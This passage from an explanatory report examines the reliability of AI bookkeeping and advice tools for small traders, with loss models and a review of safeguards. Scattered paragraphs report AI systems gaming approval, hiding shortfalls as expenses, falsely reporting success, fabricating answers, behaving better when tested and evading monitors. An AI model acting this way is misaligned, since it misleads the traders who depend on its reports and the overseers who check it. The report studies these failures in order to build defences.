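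If farmers believe that 60% of bags are good, they will pay up to 3,200 shillings and both kinds sell. If they believe that 40% are good, they will pay at most 2,800, and dealers with good bags stop selling because they would lose 100 on each. Farmers then realise that only weak bags are left and offer at most 2,000, which is less than a weak bag costs the dealer, so those dealers stop too. Nobody can sell a bag that is certainly good, even though every farmer would have paid 3,000 shillings for one.

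This calculation depends only on what farmers believe, so if every bag is good but farmers think only 40% are, dealers still can't cover their costs. Ugandan farmers who avoided fertiliser may have been sensibly avoiding a bad product, while Tanzanian farmers who did the same were giving up income by avoiding a good one. Real markets seldom close completely, because farmers differ in their beliefs and their soils, but sales can stay low for years. Farmers who stop buying also get no new evidence, like the seaweed farmers who never tracked their pod sizes.

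A credible test would help. Michelson and colleagues found that farmers would pay more for fertiliser if someone verified its quality. In the model, a verified bag is worth up to 4,000 shillings to the farmer, well above the cost of the test. But sellers had little incentive to change farmers' beliefs, likely in part because a dealer who pays to convince farmers in the district that fertiliser is good also helps every other dealer there.

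AI tools could lose traders' trust in the same way, although for now traders may trust them too much. Most of the Indian users surveyed by Kapania's team were willing to accept AI decisions. If a popular bookkeeping app turned out to have been inventing expenses, its users could not easily tell which rival apps were reliable, and might go back to notebooks.

### How far the comparison with AI tools holds

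Annan's programme worked because each transaction had one right fee, and the fees for common transactions fitted on a sheet of paper. Some questions that traders ask AI tools also have one right answer that can be published, such as the current tax rate. The question of how much profit a stall made in a week has a right answer too, but no authority can publish it, because only the owner knows what the stall bought and sold. An owner deciding whether to raise the price of a meal from 50 shillings to 55 could not look up the answer on any list.

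Fertiliser is a better comparison for these questions. Nobody can post the nitrogen content of every bag, but a laboratory can test a sample and estimate how many are weak. Researchers can likewise give a tool a few hundred questions with known answers and count the mistakes. The result is harder to apply to one buyer, though, because a tool may do well in typed Swahili and badly in spoken Luganda, while a bag contains the same nitrogen whoever buys it.

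Reputation probably restrains AI providers less than it restrains village vendors. A vendor who cheats a neighbour may also lose her as a grocery customer, and the neighbour will tell others. If one stallholder stops using Meta's Business Agent, Meta loses one user among more than a million businesses. Big providers do respond to public embarrassment. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, but users had noticed the flattery. An error that nobody notices doesn't damage the reputation of any company, large or small. Small local apps such as Invoicer are more like the village vendor, since they probably depend much more on what traders in a few markets say about them.

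Replacing a tool may be no easier than replacing a vendor, even though installing another app takes minutes and needs no permission from MTN. The new app may run on the same model as the old one and make the same mistakes. A trader with a year of sales records in one app may also be unable to transfer them.

A vendor who overcharges has usually chosen to, and can stop on learning that customers know the price. A speech recogniser that mishears Luganda won't improve just because the speaker has learned to spot its errors, so the Ghanaian result is a poor guide to plain errors and most degraded outputs. Gamed outputs are more like overcharging, even if nothing in the tool resembles a decision to cheat, because training for approval favours whatever the raters fail to catch. Better-informed raters should therefore make a difference, but mainly during training. A trader who learns to spot an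 invented expense is protected only from that trick, and the tool will keep inventing expenses until a developer retrains or corrects it.

Bold and colleagues couldn't say where in the supply chain the Ugandan fertiliser lost its quality, so the dealer may have been as ignorant as the farmer. The farmer's loss was the same whether or not the dealer intended it, but a warning to dealers would help only if they were the ones diluting the fertiliser. Similarly, someone trying to fix a bookkeeping tool needs to know whether it makes accidental errors or has learned to hide shortfalls.

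The biggest difference is that one AI model can give many traders the same wrong answer. Each Ghanaian vendor overcharged separately, so a customer could learn something by asking a neighbour what another vendor had charged for the same transfer. If one model gave every trader in a market last year's tax rate, a trader who asked the woman at the next stall to check on her phone would hear the same wrong rate, and the agreement would make both of them more confident in it.

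A shared fault is also easier to find. Annan had to send test customers to vendors in 130 villages, one transaction at a time, while a tester with a list of current tax rates could check a model's answers in an afternoon. The result would hold for every trader using the same version with the same settings, though traders usually cannot confirm that theirs match.

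## How undetected errors add up to losses

A fault that a tester could find in an afternoon can cost traders money for years if nobody tests for it. For one trader, the total is:

loss = answers a week × error rate × share of wrong answers accepted × loss per accepted error × weeks until someone notices

The owner of the example stall asks ten questions a day, six days a week. Suppose 5% of the 60 weekly answers are wrong and the owner accepts 80% of those. If each accepted error costs 125 shillings on average, the errors cost 60 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 125, or 300 shillings a week. If the right answers add nothing to profit, weekly profit falls by 10%, from 3,000 shillings to 2,700. Over a year the owner loses 15,600 shillings, about five weeks' profit.

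### What differs for a small trader

A small trader usually loses less on each mistake than a larger business does, and doesn't necessarily ask more questions. A stall that gets a tomato order wrong can't lose more than the tomatoes cost. A supermarket chain that made the same mistake would lose far more money, though perhaps a similar share of its profit.

The error rate can be higher, especially for someone who sends voice notes in Luganda or Yoruba. If it doubled to 10%, the stall's loss would double to 600 shillings a week. The owner may also accept more of the wrong answers, since checking a small order often costs more than it saves.

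But the biggest difference is how long the fault lasts. A single owner would need about 310 weeks with the tool to detect a 10% fall in profit. A chain of fifty such stalls could try the tool in 25 of them and compare their profits with those of the other 25. If the stalls' profits vary independently, the chain would detect the fall in about 13 weeks.

| | One stall | Chain of fifty stalls |
|---|---|---|
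| Stalls using the tool | 1 | 25 |
| Weekly loss at each of them (shillings) | 300 | 300 |
| Weeks until the fall is clear | 310 | 13 |
| Loss at each stall using the tool (shillings) | 93,000 | 3,900 |
| Total loss (shillings) | 93,000 | 97,500 |

The total losses are nearly the same because both the chain and the owner of a single stall need about 310 stall-weeks of bad advice to detect the fall. The chain reaches that number in three months and spreads the cost over 25 stalls, while the single owner takes six years and bears the whole cost. If bad weeks tend to follow bad weeks, with a correlation of 0.3, the chain needs about 23 weeks instead of 13.

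Few owners would use the same tool for six years, and the provider would probably replace the model long before then, so a year is a more realistic length for a fault. Fifty separate owners who each used the faulty tool for a year would lose a total of 780,000 shillings, eight times as much as the chain.

The formula can exaggerate the harm if the loss per error is estimated from all errors instead of only those the owner accepts. An order for 400 kilos of tomatoes instead of 40 would ruin the owner, but almost any owner would catch it. A smaller error, such as an order for 46 kilos, is much more likely to get through. A mistake in the books also costs nothing until the owner acts on it.

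### When the owner has no savings

Traders do act on some mistakes in the books. The tool that left out the rent reported a weekly profit of 3,400 shillings instead of 2,600. A family that spent the 3,400 would be using 800 shillings that the stall needed for rent or next week's stock.

A small loss like this can grow if the owner has no savings to cover it. Suppose the example stall's owner buys 15,000 shillings of stock each week, sells it for 20,000 and pays 2,000 in rent and other costs. The family lives on 2,900 of the remaining 3,000. When the tool's errors start to cost 300 shillings a week, the owner is 200 short and buys only 14,800 shillings of stock. The smaller stock earns 67 shillings less, so the following week the owner is 267 short. After eight weeks the errors have cost 2,400 shillings, but the owner can afford only about 9,600 shillings of stock, 5,400 less than at the start.

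Most owners would act before it came to that. They could drop the slowest-selling goods first, which would reduce sales less than the example assumes. Or the family could keep the stall the same size by spending 200 shillings less each week. The loss from the tool's mistakes would then come out of the family's money for food or school fees, and no business record would show it.

Even firms larger than a stall have trouble with bad months. FSD Kenya (2023) reports on 142 small firms in Nairobi, Kisumu and Kwale that researchers visited every week for a year. At the typical firm, monthly revenue had a standard deviation of 44% of its average, and the figure was 74% for revenue minus expenses. When revenue falls, a firm without reserves or easy credit has to cut its spending. Expenses varied more than revenue, which is consistent with a lot of cutting, although buying materials in bulk would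 produce the same pattern.

These firms had paid workers, and the study left out retailers, so its findings apply only indirectly to market stalls. Financial Access Initiative's *Big Challenges for Small Firms* (2025) draws on the same kind of weekly visits in five countries. Firms had little financial cushion, and some owners responded to unsteady income by letting workers go, which the owner of a one-person stall can't do.

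### Borrowing to replace lost stock

An owner who is short of money for stock may borrow it by phone. Tsipursky points out that a trader who buys stock on credit because of an inaccurate demand forecast bears the entire cost of the mistake.

Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2023) studied phone loans from Airtel Malawi in *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* Borrowers paid a 10% fee and had 15 days to repay. Those who missed the deadline owed another 12.5%, and another 10% if they still hadn't repaid 15 days later, for a total of 32.5%. Only 38% of borrowers repaid in full on time. Another 47% repaid in full but late, at an average cost of 27% according to J-PAL's *Digital Credit Literacy Campaign in Malawi*, and 11% repaid nothing.

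Most borrowers didn't know the loan terms, and the published late fee of 2.5% was wrong. The researchers discovered the real fees only when they got the company's loan records, after they had tested a 15-minute phone lesson that repeated the published figure. People who took the lesson knew more about the loans but also borrowed slightly more. Within nine months, the share who had defaulted at least once was 1.6 percentage points higher than the 19.7% among people who got no lesson.

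On these terms, an owner who borrowed 600 shillings to replace a spoiled tomato order would pay an extra 60 shillings if they repaid on time and at most 195 if they repaid late. The loan would add between a tenth and a third to the original loss.

Such loans are expensive, but there is little evidence that they do much harm on average. Brailovskaya and colleagues compared customers whose credit scores were just high enough for a loan with customers who just missed the cut-off. Of those who missed it, 55% were satisfied with their finances, and the share was 12 percentage points higher among those who qualified. But borrowers took an average of only $5.70 over nine months, too little to restock most stalls.

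Evidence from Kenya is similar. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Digital Credit on Kenyan Households' Resilience to Financial Shocks* reports that people with access to M-Shwari, a phone loan and savings service, coped better with financial shocks without cutting back elsewhere, but didn't save more or own more productive assets. *Digital loans challenge credit norms, boost income* (Ngugi, 2025) describes a newer Kenyan study that found gains in income and employment. One of the study's researchers, Omri Even-Tov, told Zawya that the data came from a single lender and that predatory lenders could still trap people in debt. A review on VoxEU found no study with substantial negative effects, but it found only three rigorous evaluations.

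So one bad order probably won't put a typical trader in a debt trap. Borrowing may even be better than leaving the stall half empty. If the example stall's owner spends the borrowed 600 shillings on stock and sells it at the usual mark-up, the sales bring in 800 shillings within a week, and the extra 200 covers even the highest late fee. The danger is greater when the fault continues. An owner who borrows 200 shillings every week to cover the same gap has no extra income to repay the loans, so the debt keeps growing until the owner finds the cause or runs out of credit.

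### When every stall gets the same advice

The formula also treats each trader's loss separately, which can be wrong when traders compete. Suppose ten stalls in one market each sell ten kilos of tomatoes on a normal Saturday. A tool advises one owner to order fifteen kilos and lower the price slightly. The owner sells all fifteen, mostly to the neighbours' customers. But if all ten owners get that advice, they order 150 kilos for customers who want about 100. About 50 kilos spoil, and at 60 shillings a kilo, each owner loses about 300 shillings.

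The advice was good for one stall but bad for ten. An owner who checked it against last month's sales would find nothing wrong.

Economists have studied this problem under the name algorithmic monoculture. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises a theoretical result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that when many people adopt the same algorithm, overall welfare can fall because they all make the same mistakes. This can happen even if the algorithm is better than every alternative each of them has.

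AI models seem to give unusually similar answers. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. In one version, players earned a reward only if their answer differed from another player's. Pairs of people gave the same answer 3.5% of the time, compared with 27% for pairs of copies of the same model. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies did, but more often than people. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they needed an obscure answer. They did better when the researchers told them to list many answers and pick one at random.

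Naming a city is a very different task from choosing stock for a stall. Ten owners would tell a tool about different budgets and customers, which should make its advice more varied. However, the models in the experiment were told to avoid matching answers, whereas a tool advising one stallholder normally has no information about what it told the others.

The risk of overlap rises quickly with the number of users. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) models the chance that one person's AI-assisted work overlaps with somebody else's because they used the same model:

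chance of overlap = 1 − e^(−*X*Δ)

Here *X* is the number of other users, and Δ is the extra overlap that the model causes between any two of them. If Δ is 0.05, the chance is about 10% with two other users, 39% with ten and 92% with fifty. The formula describes creative work, where originality is valuable in itself. Two stalls can both sell onions and do well, so the formula is a better guide to how fast overlap spreads than to what it costs a trader.

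Markets can also correct the problem. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, AI agents in a freight market agreed to an extreme degree on the first day, but how long the agreement lasted depended on how prices, capacity and ratings responded. Similarly, unsold tomatoes would push the price down, which would show the owners that they should order less. The correction could overshoot if the tool then recommended that all ten order only five kilos.

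The losses from uniform advice would sometimes fall on customers instead of traders. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) describes an experiment in which competing sellers each received advice designed to make them sell less. They sold less and earned higher profits than sellers who got no advice. If a tool told every food stall in a market to raise the price of a meal from 50 shillings to 55, the owners might all earn more.

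No field trial has measured what happens when a whole market follows one AI adviser. The closest evidence is about business training, and it's encouraging. McKenzie and Puerto (2021), in *Growing Markets through Business Training for Female Entrepreneurs*, tested a five-day ILO course with 3,537 women in 157 Kenyan markets. They offered the course to some of the women in 93 markets and to nobody in the other 64. That let them compare untrained women who had trained neighbours with women in markets where nobody had taken the course.

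After three years, the women who had been offered training made 15% more profit, about $2.60 a week, with no significant loss to their untrained neighbours. The markets with trained women had 17% more customers, which McKenzie and Puerto say is likely because the women kept more reliable opening hours and sold a wider range of products. A tool that encouraged variety could also bring customers to a market. The low performers in the Kenyan AI trial turned to discounts and advertising, which seem more likely to move customers between stalls than to bring new ones to the market.

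### What a trader would do without the tool

So far this section has compared tools with one that never makes a mistake, which no trader can get. The alternative is often the owner's own guess. Suppose an owner who guesses gets the Saturday tomato order badly wrong one week in ten and loses 600 shillings each time, an average of 60 shillings a week. With a tool that gets the order badly wrong one week in twenty, the average loss is 30 shillings a week, even if the owner accepts every answer. The formula counts that loss as harm, although it is half what the owner would lose by guessing.

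Many people have nobody else to ask. In a survey of rice farmers in the Indian state of Odisha, only 24% relied on government or other advisers who visit in person, and fewer than 5% got farming advice by phone or internet, according to Precision Development's *Customized Digital Advice Can Help Farmers Reduce Crop Loss* (2025). Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reports that 73% of users of its AI adviser, FarmerChat, had never had a digital adviser before.

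Simple advice by phone can help farmers. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025, *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*) randomly gave some of 13,675 rice farmers in Odisha access to a free service with weekly recorded messages and a hotline. Precision Development, which helped build and test the service, reports that harvests rose by 4.1%, or about 100 kilos of rice worth $39. Severe crop losses became 10% less common. The profit figures were too noisy to confirm a gain, but the organisation estimates that the benefits were 6 to 18 times the cost. Devex puts that cost at $0.70 per farmer in 2021 and $0.15 now.

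Text messages are cheaper still. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) combines six trials with 128,000 farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. The messages recommended fertiliser or lime, which reduces soil acidity. They raised the share of farmers who followed the advice by only 2 percentage points, but cost so little that the researchers estimate benefits of about 46 times the cost at large scale. That estimate relies on other studies of how much the products increase yields, because the trials didn't measure them.

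Fabregas and colleagues also found that farmers reported using more lime than the purchase records showed. Digital Green says 70% of FarmerChat users applied its advice within 30 days, but that figure comes from farmers' own reports, so the real share may be lower.

For traders, the best comparison is business training. *Small business training to improve management practices in developing countries* (McKenzie, 2021) combined many trials and found that training raises profits and sales by 5% to 10% on average. For the example stall, that would be 150 to 300 shillings a week. The Kenyan course cost about $250 per woman, while the GPT-4 mentor in the Kenyan AI trial cost a few dollars per owner. For the same money, an AI adviser that did half as much good as a course could reach many more traders.

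Cheap advice doesn't always work, as Mehmood found with business training by text message. The farm services had an advantage over AI tools because people decided what advice to give. In Odisha, agronomists answered the farmers' questions, and in the farm text-message trials an organisation chose each recommendation before sending it. An AI tool writes a new answer every time, and usually nobody reads it before the trader does.

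The Kenyan AI trial is the most direct evidence against the optimistic view. Low performers did worse with the AI mentor than with only some business guides, which is close to having no adviser. A planned trial of Digital Green's chatbot in 600 Kenyan villages will measure farmers' yields and income, according to *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*.

### When the benefit is larger

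Using the tool is worthwhile when:

right answers used × gain from each > wrong answers accepted × loss from each

The example stall's owner gets 57 right answers a week and loses 300 shillings to the wrong ones. If the owner uses all 57, each has to be worth a little over 5 shillings to cover the loss. At 50 shillings an hour, that is about six minutes of the owner's time. A tool that saves ten minutes a question is clearly worth using if the owner can do something useful with the time, but one that saves only two minutes isn't unless its advice also raises profit. If 10% of the answers were wrong, each right answer would have to save about 13 minutes.

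These gains and losses are relative to what the owner would have done without the tool. A tool is therefore most likely to help with tasks the owner does badly or not at all, such as recording who owes money. It has less to offer an experienced trader on the price of onions.

The size of each decision also matters. An owner who loses 125 shillings on a wrong answer can open as usual the next day, and over a year the gains from hundreds of right answers can make up for many such losses. But suppose a tool recommends that the owner put all 15,000 shillings of stock money into a new product. The product has a 95% chance of earning 10,000 shillings, twice what the usual stock earns before rent and other costs, and a 5% chance of losing everything. On average the owner gains 8,750 shillings instead of 5,000, but one in twenty owners who follow the advice will have nothing left to sell.

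## Safeguards that do not depend on the trader's checking

A developer could stop a tool from recommending that an owner put all 15,000 shillings of stock money into one new product. That limit would protect the owner even if the owner did not check the advice. Helpers, providers, outside testers and lawmakers can offer similar protection, but each safeguard has drawbacks, and a misaligned tool can get past most of them.

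### Books that have to match the cash

A bookkeeping tool can end each day by stating how much money the owner should have, such as 6,200 shillings in the cash box and 1,850 in the mobile money account. Counting takes a minute or two, and the owners Beaman and colleagues studied knew their cash well.

Software can also check a tool's totals against the tool's own entries, which takes none of the owner's time. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the test in which models' balance sheets often didn't match their own entries, tried this. A fixed program recalculated the balance sheet from the model's entries, showed the model where the two versions differed without giving it the right answer, and let it revise once. The share of balance sheets that were exactly right rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in the three models tested.

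The same feedback made the models worse at reporting problems in the documents. The team had planted contradictions in some sets, and the right response was to identify the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. With feedback, Claude Haiku 4.5 did this 52 points less often and Qwen 3 did it 17 points less often. Gemini 3 Flash did it 13 points less often, but that drop could be chance. When told that its totals disagreed, a model tended to make them agree, as when a 400-shilling shortfall at the vegetable stall is recorded as a transport expense.

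A developer can block that trick by requiring a receipt or the owner's approval for every expense, and by listing any shortfall on its own line in the accounts. The tool could still attach the wrong receipt. Among Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right accounts and amounts, 52% cited the wrong documents, and firmer instructions barely helped. A stall's books are much simpler than most of those in the test, and on the easiest sets Gemini got 95% of balance sheets exactly right. But those sets came with complete paperwork, and a cash sale of onions usually leaves none.

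### Messages that come from system records

The simulated booking assistant hid failed bookings because reporting them earned bad ratings. A developer can design a tool so that the model doesn't report whether a transaction succeeded. For example, when an owner pays a supplier, the "paid" message would come directly from the payment company's record.

False reports of success are common enough to justify the work of guarding against them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight families of models. The models failed at 1,730 of the tasks. In the airline and retail tasks, they falsely reported success in 45% and 47% of their failures, for example by telling a customer that a return was under way when the shop's database contained no return. In the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the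 result independently, the figure was 3%. Advani cautions that this check may not explain the whole gap, because the telecoms tasks also differed in other ways.

If a tool sends 600 shillings to a tomato supplier but loses its connection before the confirmation arrives, it may pay twice by trying again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a step that checks whether an action has already happened before repeating it. This step made agents more reliable without changing the underlying model.

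Records protect the owner less when the tool receives only some of them. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke files, databases and web services that four AI agents were using. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of the runs ended in a confident false answer. Agents that were refused access mostly admitted it. The worst fault was incomplete data, which led to false answers 38% of the time. One agent that received half the rows reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

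Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that combined a stronger model with checks in ordinary code, such as whether the figures in an answer appeared anywhere in the data. The share of runs with false answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The monitor made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, so it could add considerably to the cost of a task.

Adding the rows again would not have caught the $32,000, because the sum was right for the rows the agent had. The software would need a separate count, such as the number of payments the mobile money company recorded that day.

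### Reviewing a decision the owner has already made

A tool can also wait for a person to decide and then object if something looks wrong. The best evidence for this approach comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its AI Consult tool, built on GPT-4o, reads a clinician's notes in the background. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow if it has advice the clinician may open, and red if it has a serious concern. The clinician has to read a red alert before continuing but can overrule it.

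*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics, where a random half of the clinicians had an AI decision-support tool. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

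The tool had much less effect in the first month. Clinicians left many red alerts unresolved, so Penda began coaching them and showing them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell from 35–40% to 20%.

| Errors in | Reduction, first month | Reduction, main period | Main period, graded by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% | 46.5% |
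| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 19.4% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 21.5% |

The last column shows that GPT-4.1 rated the improvement in treatment as much larger than the doctors did. Any provider that uses a model to grade its own product could overestimate the product's benefit in the same way.

OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The doctors also judged written records, so clinicians who learned to write better notes could have appeared to give better care. A later trial, run by a separately led team that included Penda staff, makes this concern more serious. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,347 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Notes were clearly better with the tool, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians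 had it and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data are consistent with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may have a modest benefit that the trial was too small to confirm.

Penda's clinicians could judge the tool's advice. Most were clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. Michigan Public (2026) describes one of them, Njeri, who heard a whoosh through the stethoscope that suggested an infant had a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day and credited the tool. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A stallholder has no comparable way to check a pricing recommendation.

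Even trained clinicians made poor use of the alerts. Experts who reviewed 1,000 alerts for Agweyu and colleagues rated almost 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely sound and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice completely in only 19.5% of cases, and the experts judged 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified.

The same design could still suit a stall. The owner would type in an order for 40 kilos of tomatoes, and the tool would warn them only if this was far more than the stall had sold on recent Saturdays. Because the owner decides first, they are no worse off than before if the tool gives no warning. The running cost is low. In the Kenyan trial, model use cost about $0.04 per patient.

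A misaligned tool could pass by raising only objections that owners readily accept, such as that they should charge more. If the provider counted accepted alerts as successes, it would train the tool to produce more of these alerts and fewer unwelcome ones. The provider would therefore have to judge alerts by what happened to the stock.

### Mentors, groups and training

Someone who knows the market can check advice that software can't. In *Mentors or Teachers?*, Brooks, Donovan and Johnson (2018) matched inexperienced women who ran very small businesses in a Nairobi slum with successful owners from the same community. The inexperienced women's profits rose by 20% on average, but the gain faded as the pairs stopped meeting. A formal business class changed how other women ran their businesses but didn't raise their profits. The mentors seem to have helped because they knew things like which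 supplier was cheaper. A language model is unlikely to have learned such things from the web.

Traders could afford to have a bookkeeper review their accounts if the bookkeeper covered many stalls. Suppose a bookkeeper earns 8,000 shillings for a 40-hour week and spends 15 minutes on each stall. That covers 160 stalls a week at 50 shillings each. If a faulty tool costs the example stall 300 shillings a week, the review pays for itself once it prevents a sixth of that loss. But a hurried bookkeeper who reads only the tidy summary will miss the same invented expense that the owner did.

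Traders' groups can share information without paying anyone. In *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, Cai and Szeidl (2018) randomly placed Chinese firms in small groups whose managers met every month for a year. The firms' revenue rose by 8.1% compared with firms that had no meetings. These firms were much larger than market stalls. Managers also shared more useful information when they weren't competing with each other, so stalls that sell the same tomatoes to the same customers may have less to gain.

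A group of traders could also test a tool. If 20 stalls like the one in the example drew lots to decide which half used the tool, they would need about 31 weeks to detect a 10% fall in profit, while one owner would need many years. The group would have to compare members' actual profits, not just the tool's answers, and traders may not want to show their neighbours those figures.

Training individual users has a mixed record. The phone lesson on digital loans in Malawi improved people's knowledge, but slightly more of them defaulted. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (2021), Badrinathan gave people in the Indian state of Bihar about an hour of training at home in spotting false news, which made no significant difference on average. In *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues tested a longer programme, several months of classroom sessions,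 with more than 13,000 students in Bihar. It worked better: the students improved at telling true information from false, and the improvement was still there months later.

Both trials were about news, and few stallholders can attend months of classes. Training might teach a trader to ask where a tax rate came from, but it can't supply the missing sales records that made a profit figure wrong. A trader who has learned to ask for an explanation could also accept a convincing one from the tool even if it is wrong.

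### What a provider can test

A provider can give a new feature to a random half of its traders and judge it by their profits instead of their ratings, as in the earlier comparison of 310 stalls with 310 others. Even careful ratings may not show whether the result that matters has improved. In the Penda research, doctors' ratings of the notes improved, but the later trial could not confirm that patients did better.

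The profit figures must not come only from the tool's own books. A tool that left out the rent would make every stall in its group look more profitable, and the provider would conclude that the feature had worked. The provider could phone a sample of owners and ask how much cash, stock and debt they have. This costs far more than reading a dashboard, and noisy answers would increase the number of traders needed. The provider should also report results separately for struggling businesses, since the average in the Kenyan AI trial hid their losses.

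Penda used another method that would suit traders. AI Consult ran silently for the clinicians who were not shown its advice, and stored the alerts it would have displayed. A stock adviser could do the same for a month, storing its recommended orders while the owners placed their own. The provider could then see which recommended orders would have left tomatoes to rot, without any owner losing money on them. It would learn less about orders that were too small, since missed sales leave no record.

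Many providers would rather have a second AI model check the first, which is cheap and quick, but models often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their mistakes were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

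To see what this means for a check, suppose two models each make mistakes on a share *p* of questions, with a correlation of ρ between their errors. When the first is wrong, the chance that the second is wrong too is:

*p* + ρ(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.08, the second model misses 8% of the first one's mistakes if their errors are uncorrelated, and about 60% if ρ is 0.56.

Buying the models from different companies doesn't solve this. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models from different companies shared errors about as much as strong models from the same one. The strong models shared far fewer errors with small open models, but the small models were less accurate, and a vote that included them did slightly worse than the three strong models alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across 71 models on multiple-choice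 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random, and more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often.

Model judges are especially weak at catching false reports of success. Advani asked five models which conversations had really ended well and scored their answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even with a full description of the task. Confident closing messages misled them. A simple statistical program that Advani trained on known cases scored 0.83 and ran 3,300 times faster.

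That program recognises typical wording, so it would fail if a provider rewarded the tool for avoiding its flags. The tool could learn other ways to word a report of a booking that never happened. In an early version of Kaynar and colleagues' monitor, a model judge rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones, so they moved most of the final check into ordinary code.

### Disguised customers and public tests

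Outsiders can test an AI adviser without the provider's help by posing as customers, as Annan's testers did with mobile money agents. They would invent a stall, decide exactly what it bought and sold in a week, and send the adviser the details as voice notes in Luganda or Hausa. Because they made up the stall, they would know its true profit, which a real owner often doesn't.

Such a test could be fairly small. To find out whether a tool that gets 5% of questions wrong in English gets 10% wrong in Luganda, testers would need about 340 questions in each language (with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power). At two minutes a question, that is about 11 hours per language, plus the time to write the questions and mark the answers.

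Testers have to sound like traders, because a model may behave better when it detects a test or when the speaker is fluent. Its score would then overstate how well it serves a market woman with a noisy phone. Testers also need new questions each time, since a provider can train its tool on old ones.

New York City's business chatbot illustrates the uses and limits of public testing. The city launched it in October 2023 to help business owners with local rules. In March 2024, journalists at The Markup and THE CITY reported that it had told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal. It also gave landlords wrong advice about tenants with housing vouchers. The journalists could prove the errors because the city's laws are public.

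Offenhartz (2024) reported days later, in *New York City's AI chatbot*, that the city had kept the chatbot running. Officials added a notice telling users to double-check its answers and not to treat them as professional advice. When a reporter then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). A notice like this also leaves the checking to the business owner, who had turned to the chatbot for help with the rules.

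The chatbot stayed online for nearly two more years. The city improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions it would take. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations had cost nearly $600,000, and that the city had taken it down by 4 February. A member of Mamdani's transition team had read the journalists' reports, so their testing did matter, but only after a change of mayor and a budget gap.

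New York has newsrooms with the time and skill to test a chatbot. A bookkeeping app with 2,000 users in Port Harcourt is much less likely to attract reporters, so a regulator or university would probably have to pay for the tests. The tester would also need some power over the provider, such as the right to make it publish the results.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars. At a panel in March 2024, the head of New York's small business department mentioned the case and said, "That can't happen to government."

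The decision doesn't bind courts in Africa or India, but its reasoning is easy to apply to a company that is responsible for its own products. A small trader's case would be harder to prove. The passenger had a screenshot, a published fare rule and a specific sum to claim. The trader would have to show that the pricing advice was wrong, that they relied on it and that it reduced their profit.

Consumer laws differ on whether a trader counts as a consumer at all:

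- India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 covers paid services and generally excludes purchases for a commercial purpose. It makes an exception for goods that people use only to earn a living through self-employment, which could help a stallholder if courts apply it to a paid app. Somebody using a free chatbot would have a weaker claim. The Act's product-liability rules also leave out purely commercial or economic loss.
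- Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Act of 2018 has a broader definition, which includes anyone who receives a service.
- Kenya's Consumer Protection Act of 2012 prohibits false or misleading claims about services. It might apply to a provider that advertised accurate accounts and knew they were often wrong.
- Ghana still had no general consumer-protection act in 2025, so a trader there would depend more on contract and negligence law.

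Lawmakers wrote these Acts before chatbots gave business advice, and it isn't clear how courts would apply them.

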